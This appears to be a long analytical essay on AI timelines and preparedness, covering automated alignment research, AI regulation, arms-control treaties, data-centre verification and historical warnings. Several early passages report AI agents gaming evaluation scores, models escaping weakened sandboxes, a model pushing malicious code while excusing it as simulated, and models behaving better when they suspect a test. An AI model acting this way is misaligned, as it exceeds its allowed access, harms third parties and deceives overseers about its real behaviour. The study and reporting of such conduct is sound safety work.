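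AI has done best on problems where a computer can score the answer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how much a capable AI can learn from a weaker teacher, a question the Superalignment team had studied in 2023. It matters because people will one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The teacher was a small language model, and the student was a model eight times larger. The teacher judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and the student trained on those judgements. A student scored 0 if it did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a student trained on correct judgements.

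Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. They reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents did much better when each began with a different line of research. When they chose for themselves, they soon converged on the same few ideas.

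The methods did less well in other settings. The team tried two of them on mathematics and coding problems, and one failed on coding. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. The 0.97 result is good evidence that AI can search quickly for methods that do well on a test, but much weaker evidence about how soon those methods will make a leading model safer.

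A later experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, addressed some of these weaknesses. It covered ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a remedy. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score. For all ten faults, the best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

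Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising remedies. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Cheating was less of a problem this time. A monitor detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to try to get a lucky score.

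One part of the study came close to what OpenAI had planned in 2023. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 did much of the measurable work of aligning the model, bringing its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

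However, the agents were working on faults that people had already found and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. In 48 hours, an agent can run 96 half-hour experiments one after another, but only one experiment that lasts two days. They think alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

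The figures for capability research have a similar limitation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic applies mainly to well-defined tasks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, no comparable estimate shows that alignment research as a whole has doubled its pace, and there is no single score for measuring it.

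### Where the work needs judgement

In early 2026, the safety research group Redwood Research tested how much AI could do with little supervision, and the gap between easily checked work and other work was already large. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software projects in which AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. With a similar set-up, AI did between a day and a few weeks of useful work on small safety projects. The biggest obstacle was poor judgement. The AI made bad choices or wrongly judged results to be good, and the researcher often had to compensate by having it do a lot of extra low-value work.

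Even before newer, more capable models came out, the researcher expected that AI would soon be able to automate many weeks of well-specified safety research. But AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its other abilities. One possible reason is that developers can train a model thoroughly on a task only if they can tell when it has succeeded.

Poor judgement could slow the research down or, worse, lead people to believe that they had finished. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of automated researchers helps to align the next and to estimate whether it is safe. The paper assumes that the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Even then, developers can't measure alignment directly in a dangerous system, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results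 imply about situations they haven't tested. People are often bad at this, and an AI that learns from their approval will learn to produce work that looks right to them, so any remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss.

Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But suppose they all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems think, and all miss the fault if that assumption is wrong. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss the fault is at least one in ten. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such an assumption, and they could produce far more studies than anyone has time to compare.

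Human researchers also make shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Experiments eventually forced them to give up the idea, and the delay harmed nobody. Like MIRI, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers might discover a shared mistake too late to correct it.

Researchers have proposed methods for supervising such work, but these may not be ready. In one method, two AI systems debate a claim so that a person can judge a few simple points instead of the whole argument. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent this method, and three co-authors think existing versions may not work for safety assessments. Some of the simpler points still need difficult judgements, and the method has no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

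The paper shows how automated research could go wrong without estimating how likely that is. It also suggests ways to find out, such as giving an AI the early notes from a finished project that isn't in its training data and seeing whether it reaches the right conclusions. If AI did well on many such tests, a large speed-up would be much more believable. Without that evidence, the hoped-for fivefold and tenfold gains apply only to the parts of the work that are easiest to check.

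### How much alignment improved in 2026

One of the year's encouraging results came from a test of whether models respect limits on their access. Anthropic placed each model in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and deliberately weakened it so that the model could reach things outside. It then recorded how often the model used outside credentials or files. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's November article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic released all three within about five months, so if the change is real, developers can sometimes correct a serious fault quickly.

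But the models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is in use.

The effect could be large enough to explain the whole improvement. Suppose a model uses outside access 39% of the time when it believes its situation is real and 1.6% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, its overall rate will be 3.1%, which is what Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2. Such a model would be no better than Mythos 5 when it believed its situation was real.

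Suspicion of being tested may not explain the low rate. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion explained the low rate, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse than Mythos 5.2, but the two were almost equal. This suggests a real improvement, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

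A model can also behave badly while suspecting that it is being tested. During AISI's July test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In the same investigation, AISI (2026) found that telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The model's stated belief that its targets were simulated therefore looks more like an excuse for the attacks than their cause.

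Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because a misaligned model would have a reason to fake it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test, but they more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Two expert teams examined the same incident for months without settling the question, so confirming a fix may take much longer than making it.

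The conditions for confirming that a safety method works are also getting worse. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. If that continues, researchers in 2030 may have better methods than today's but find it harder to show that those methods work.

### Safety measures that are ready at any time

Google DeepMind has chosen safety research that could be useful at short notice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) considered it plausible that developers would build very powerful AI by 2030. They acknowledged that some theoretical approaches could give stronger guarantees, but doubted that these would be ready in time. They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach of measures that developers could quickly add to the way they already build AI.

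The approach has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train the model to behave well, using AI to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they also restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a spy. They can improve either part without waiting for a complete theory, and if powerful AI arrives early, they can use whatever they have. A project that needs 12 years and produces nothing until the end would be worthless if powerful AI arrived before then.

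This is a sensible way to prepare for an unknown date, but it narrows the problem. Shah and colleagues plan for AI at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, and leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. They also assume capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort, so tests on one generation of models are informative about the next. They don't assume the generations will be years apart. If AI research speeds up enough, developers might have only weeks to learn from each generation, and the plan would rely on AI to do more of the safety work. The problems with judgement that Bowkis and colleagues describe would then apply to DeepMind as well.

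According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano thinks existing methods are so far behind that developers should pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. The prospects are better with ten years, because quick measures would probably improve a great deal and researchers would have time for several rounds of slower work, especially if AI shortened each round.

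The danger is that every company makes the same choice as DeepMind, and the slow work never starts. OpenAI's leaders moved in that direction when they closed the Superalignment team. Each company may be right that it can't wait for a theory, even if MIRI is right that superintelligence requires one. Work that takes eight years, as general relativity did, has to begin by the end of 2028 to finish by the end of 2036. If it starts later, extra money won't make up the lost time unless AI can do that kind of thinking faster than people can.

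## How long laws, regulators and treaties take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of advanced models for breaking the rules until August 2026. Politicians spent the first three of those years deciding what the law would require, and officials spent the next two writing guidance, hiring staff and setting up procedures. It is too early to know whether the new powers will change how companies behave. All of this counts towards the law's lead time, so the date when a parliament passes a law or governments sign a treaty is a poor guide to when it starts to protect anyone.

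### Five years to enforce the EU AI Act

According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, national governments settled their position on the AI Act in December 2022, reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later and gave final approval in May 2024. The Parliament backed the deal by 523 votes to 46, so even a law with broad support took three years to get from proposal to final approval.

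The rules for the most capable models were a late addition. The Commission had sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, which suits a program for screening job applicants better than a chatbot that can attempt almost anything. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes how governments added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022 and how, six months later, the Parliament proposed fuller rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. The EU gained enforceable powers over such models three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It might have taken much longer if it had not already been debating a bill it could amend.

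The duties on these models began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. The European Commission's AI Office spent that year talking with developers about how to comply and building the expertise to use its powers, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can now demand information, test a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before these powers took effect.

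Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. The journalist Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff when its powers began, including 38 who worked on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to help with enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined the safety team, it would have 76 members. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office may therefore take several more years to hire enough staff for its job.

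Other parts of the Act are further behind. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies would have to follow were not ready. Governments gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the deadline. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rules for stand-alone systems will now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will start in August 2028.

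If the EU keeps to these dates, the whole process will have taken seven years and three months. A similar law proposed at the end of 2026 would give its regulator full powers over advanced models in early 2032 and apply in full in early 2034. Both dates fall within ten years. But if a superhuman AI researcher arrives by mid-2028, as most of the simple extrapolations in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update suggest, even a legislature working twice as fast as the EU would give its regulator those powers about a year too late.

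### Faster routes in Britain and the United States

The UK created an expert body much more quickly because it gave the body no legal powers and so needed no new law. In April 2023, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It published its first test results for leading models in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. The institute's later investigation of Mythos 5 shows that it can do difficult technical work. However, it relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. It also had no authority to stop a release, and the government had put off deciding who should have that authority.

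The US government has also moved fastest when it has not needed Congress. The executive order of June 2026 asked companies for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that set no deadlines, but by early December they had agreed to some. Stan reports that, besides hiring auditors, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have gone from a general promise to specific steps in about four months. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

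Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would create legal duties. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving states free to pass stricter laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would add | Who would test models |
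|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A licence for each advanced model before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow | Government staff inside the companies |

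The SAFE AI Act could have the largest effect on how much time there is to prepare. Its regulator could require a minimum level of human oversight in AI research, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

None of these proposals is law, and a promising start is weak evidence of how long Congress will take. *Congress moves at tech pace* celebrates the original FRONTIER Act, which six members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, only seven weeks after a discussion draft that contained its main provisions. More than four months later, Congress had not passed it, and Trahan's Republican partner had not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. When its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release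 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its measures would begin in December 2028. Hashim calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. Over a ten-year horizon, 18 months is modest, and the government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, before the new regulator was fully staffed. For the first 18 months, though, the Secretary would lack the inspectors and standards that would help in deciding when to order one.

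### Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

International agreements have usually taken longer than national laws. In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, distrusted the proposed inspections and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

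In 1957 governments settled for a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, up from one in 1946.

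| Treaty | Time to decide | Time to build | Time until it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Five years, from the opening of talks in 1958 to signature in August 1963 | Two months, to October 1963 | Its three original members obeyed at once, but China tested in the atmosphere until 1980 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 22 years from the Baruch Plan to signature in July 1968 | 20 months, to March 1970 | Inspectors lacked strong tools for finding secret sites until at least 1997 |
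| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 13 years, from a working group in 1980 to signature in January 1993 | Four years, to April 1997 | The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023 |

Governments did not negotiate seriously for most of the 22 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each put forward a draft in 1965 and agreed on a text in 1968, so once both wanted a treaty, they needed about three years to write one. Governments might write an AI treaty as quickly once they wanted one, but we can't predict from the nuclear record when that will be, and ten years could easily pass before then.

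The last column of the table also shows why counting signatures can be misleading. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections, but inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, they discovered a large secret weapons programme. The agency approved a model agreement for stronger inspections in 1997, 27 years after the treaty came into force, and each country still had to accept it separately.

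The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to negotiate than the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it included an inspection system. Negotiators had to agree on how inspectors could enter commercial chemical plants without exposing trade secrets, and several governments held trial inspections during the talks. After countries signed, a preparatory commission spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, about three years after Britain proposed a draft, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The AI treaties under discussion resemble the chemical case, because inspectors would have to enter private facilities full of valuable secrets.

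### What made some agreements quick

The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and their leaders wanted to show that they could cooperate. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text in less than two weeks.

They could work that fast because diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the American and British governments had proposed a draft of a partial ban two months before the crisis. Only three governments had to agree. They also left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. An underground explosion could look like an earthquake on distant instruments, and the Soviet Union would not accept enough inspections to settle the doubtful cases. The treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere,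 in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance.

That compromise let both superpowers keep developing weapons through underground tests. Countries did not sign a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force. An AI agreement could also be reached quickly if it covered only what satellites can see, such as the construction of giant data centres. But it would do little to limit new algorithms or what companies run in existing data centres.

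A drafted text can save years even without a crisis. In 1982, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut their long-range nuclear weapons. They signed it in 1991. Its replacement, New START, took about one year to negotiate because officials on both sides already knew how to count the weapons and inspect the bases. Drafting an AI treaty is therefore worthwhile even when no government is ready to sign one.

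Governments can also agree quickly when the countries with most to lose stay away. In Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, Robichaud, who makes grants on nuclear security, explains that a treaty banning nuclear weapons was ready in 2017 and in force by 2021. No country with nuclear weapons has signed it. Robichaud sees its value in making the weapons less acceptable, which may matter over time, but it has not removed any warheads. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

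The Baruch Plan shows that a crisis, a small number of essential parties and a draft text are not enough to produce a treaty. In 1946 atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities, only two governments really had to agree, and American officials had a detailed proposal. But the plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. This weakens the hope, also expressed in Plan A, that the country behind in a race will welcome an agreement to stop it. China might accept limits that bound both sides equally from the first day, but it would have much less reason to accept limits that left an American lead in place until inspectors were satisfied.

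Only a few governments are still essential to an AI treaty, and negotiators could start from the draft by MIRI's governance team. None of those governments has yet had a shock comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, and such a shock can't be planned. Engineers can improve verification in the meantime.

### Checking what happens inside a data centre

Scott Alexander, writing about Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the technology for monitoring AI data centres could be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations building it, so he knows the field but also has a reason to be hopeful. His estimate covers only the technology. Governments would also have to reach a political agreement and set up the rest of Plan A's system for tracking chips, and auditors would have to install the equipment and check it for tampering. Much of that would take additional time.

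Other estimates are less precise and somewhat longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published at the University of Oxford, finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made", even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One of its schemes would require designing, manufacturing and installing special-purpose hardware throughout the data centres. The main uncertainty in the estimate is whether governments will make a serious effort, since none has yet made one on the scale required.

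Brundage (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, finds only that states could "eventually" verify compliance, after significant progress on a list of research problems. He describes six approaches that could back each other up. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each approach caught a large violation half the time, and they failed independently, a violator would escape all six less than 2% of the time. These odds are invented, but they illustrate why several imperfect methods could be ready sooner than one perfect method. In practice, a government determined to cheat would try to defeat all six together, so its chance of escaping would be higher.

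*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that governments need no new technology to look for large data centres, because they can already track electricity use, hardware imports and financial transactions. These methods work without the other country's permission, but they cannot reliably show what software a data centre is running. Inspectors could learn more on site if the country let them in. Special hardware could reveal still more, but the millions of existing chips made without it would have to be dealt with.

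By 2026, engineers had begun to test the more advanced verification methods on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Devices on the network copy the data passing between the chips, and an inspector can rerun part of the work to see whether the results match what the operator declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification equipment on racks of servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both failures and successes. Tests like these are the right kind of evidence for judging whether the methods are ready, but the largest data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips. A method that works on one rack may be too slow, expensive or easy to evade at that size.

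Governments can fund verification technology before they agree on a treaty. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to build test equipment and eventually a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. Suppose, with invented figures, that the technology takes two years to develop, a treaty takes three years to negotiate and the equipment then takes one year to install. Inspections could begin after four years if development and negotiation start at the same time, but only after six if governments wait for the treaty before funding the technology.

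Developing verification methods early might also shorten treaty talks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that good verification could encourage countries to make agreements, as it has in the past. The nuclear test ban supports this, since governments first agreed to ban the tests they could detect. But detection helps only governments that already want a deal, so it alone would not have saved the Baruch Plan.

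### How long agreements last

Preparations finished in time also have to last until transformative AI arrives, and then for as long as the danger continues. Arms control agreements vary widely in how long they last. The table shows how many years each of five major agreements was in effect. The ABM Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range.

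| Agreement | In effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 30 years, 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 31 years, 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START | 15 years, 1994–2009 | It expired on schedule |
| New START | 12 years, 2011–2023 | Russia suspended it, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Two years and four months, 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |

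Four of these five lasted more than ten years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are all still in force. This looks better than the 50% risk of failure within a decade that one of Plan A's authors estimated for a slowdown agreement. But famous treaties tend to be the ones that lasted, and these mostly limited weapons that both sides could do without. An agreement to slow AI would require countries to give up something they expected to make them much richer, so a 50% risk is still plausible.

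An agreement can also stop working before it formally ends. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so inspectors visited for only about nine of the treaty's 15 years. There was also a 14-month gap between START and New START, which are often counted together as a three-decade success. Neither country used the gap to rush ahead, partly because missiles and submarines take years to build. A gap that long in an AI agreement could be enough time for an entire takeoff, if *AI 2027* is right about how fast takeoff would be.

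The Iran nuclear deal failed even though its verification worked. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying with the limits. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 because he thought the terms were too weak, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The US Senate had not ratified the deal as a treaty, so a new president could leave it without asking Congress. Better monitoring of data centres would not protect an AI agreement from a similar withdrawal.

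Domestic measures can be just as fragile. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it 15 months later. The voluntary accord of September 2026 could end as easily. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, which is a good reason to accept a slower process when there is time for it. The UK's institute has survived a change of government and a new name without a statute behind it, but it is easier to keep because it cannot block the release of a model.

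Rules on AI must also change as the technology does. A limit on computing power becomes weaker whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train a model, whereas a limit on nuclear warheads can stay the same for 15 years because stored warheads don't become more powerful. The EU took seven months to postpone part of its own law. At the rate of progress assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, the computing power needed to train a given model would fall by almost half in that time.

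## What earlier warnings about dangerous technologies achieved

Past responses to warnings about dangerous technologies are evidence of how much a decade of warning helps. Leó Szilárd had the idea behind the atomic bomb 12 years before the United States used one. Chemists warned that industrial gases threatened the ozone layer 11 years before anyone reported a hole in it. Programmers had almost 30 years to prepare computers for the year 2000, and cryptographers have known since 1994 that a quantum computer could break the codes that protect most of the internet. In all four cases, governments and companies let much of the time pass before they acted on the scale required. Biologists acted much faster in the 1970s, when they paused some of their own DNA experiments, but the danger they feared was already in their laboratories.

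### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

In September 1933 Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of a way to release the energy inside atoms. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, each reaction could set off two more, and the energy would grow explosively. This was five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that makes such a chain reaction possible (Bernstein, 1987, *Leo Szilard*). Szilárd applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

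Szilárd's patent achieved very little. MIRI's *New report* summarises a 2015 study of his efforts that Katja Grace did for the institute. It isn't clear whether he wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither. Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains why officials had good reason to ignore it. Szilárd knew of no element that behaved as he needed. In his main example, carbon and beryllium passed neutrons back and forth, which required pairs of bound neutrons that nobody had observed. Even if this had worked, each reaction would have led to only one more, so there would have been no explosion.

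Those early years did prepare Szilárd himself. When news of fission arrived in January 1939, he quickly saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for, and he asked other physicists not to publish anything that could help Germany build a bomb. According to *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In April his team published evidence that uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting about fission. According to MIRI, the paper caused several major powers to start weapons programmes, so Joliot-Curie's refusal alone defeated the agreement.

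Szilárd had more success with other secrets. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Szilárd persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists mismeasured graphite and relied instead on heavy water, which came from plants the Allies could sabotage. But Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so Fermi's silence may not have mattered. Grace thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that it was far behind the American one for other reasons.

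Szilard's best-known warning is the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard* that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Grace and Wellerstein doubt this, and the dates support them. Roosevelt set up a committee that achieved little in three years. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was practicable and sent the Americans a report, which the committee's chairman filed without showing it to his own scientists. The United States committed itself fully only in 1942, after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had flown over to find out why nobody had replied. It then spent more than 100 times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

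Eleven years of warning produced about three years of large-scale work, and that work created the weapon. Szilárd had feared that Germany alone would have the bomb, and Germany never built one. But some Manhattan Project scientists passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, a petition by 70 scientists failed to prevent the bombing of Japan, and the first plan for international control collapsed within a few years. Ord finds some notable successes but no clear benefit overall.

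Funding Szilárd's early experiments might have made things worse. Hargittai writes that Szilárd was later glad he had not begun searching for a chain reaction in Britain, because the results might have given Germany the bomb first. Soares has a similar worry about research that advances AI capabilities along with alignment. An early start helps only if people can work on safety without also speeding up the dangerous technology.

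### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's team at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg decided not to go ahead. The following year, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting where he spoke were excited and worried, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

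*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) reports that in July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary halt to some kinds of experiment, and that every laboratory complied. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and agreed to end the halt, match precautions to the danger of each experiment, and rule out a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and required the scientists it funded to follow them, and companies did so voluntarily.

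National rules came about four years after the first objection. The biologists who saw the danger also led the field, so they could stop the work by not doing it. They also expected the government to regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. AI developers have the same motive, but an AI company that paused for a year might lose its business, a far greater loss than the discovery a biologist might have lost to a rival.

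Asilomar is weak evidence about what long warnings achieve, because the participants hardly discussed dangers more than five years away. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. One of them, David Baltimore, said that the participants had enough to do dealing with what was already possible.

The Asilomar conference is weak evidence that its precautions would have worked against a real threat, because the recombinant DNA experiments they covered turned out to be fairly safe. One precaution was to use bacteria engineered to die outside the laboratory, but these were hardier than scientists had believed.

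Grace gives an example of how the value of precautions depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and new precautions halve the rate. They solve half the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by a month. Similarly, a safety method that halves the rate of serious AI failures could be valuable or nearly useless, depending on whether people survive the first failure.

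### The ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to another oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

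The first response was fairly quick. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the hypothesis in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Only a few other countries did the same, and manufacturers kept finding other uses for the gases. The academy's estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy also fell, from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% by 1984. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

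Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third each spring. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which form in the extreme cold of polar winter and make chlorine far more destructive. Damage that people had expected to build up over many decades was already severe over Antarctica.

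In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the agreement in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Every country has now joined. The ozone layer is recovering, although the hole will probably not close until the 2060s.

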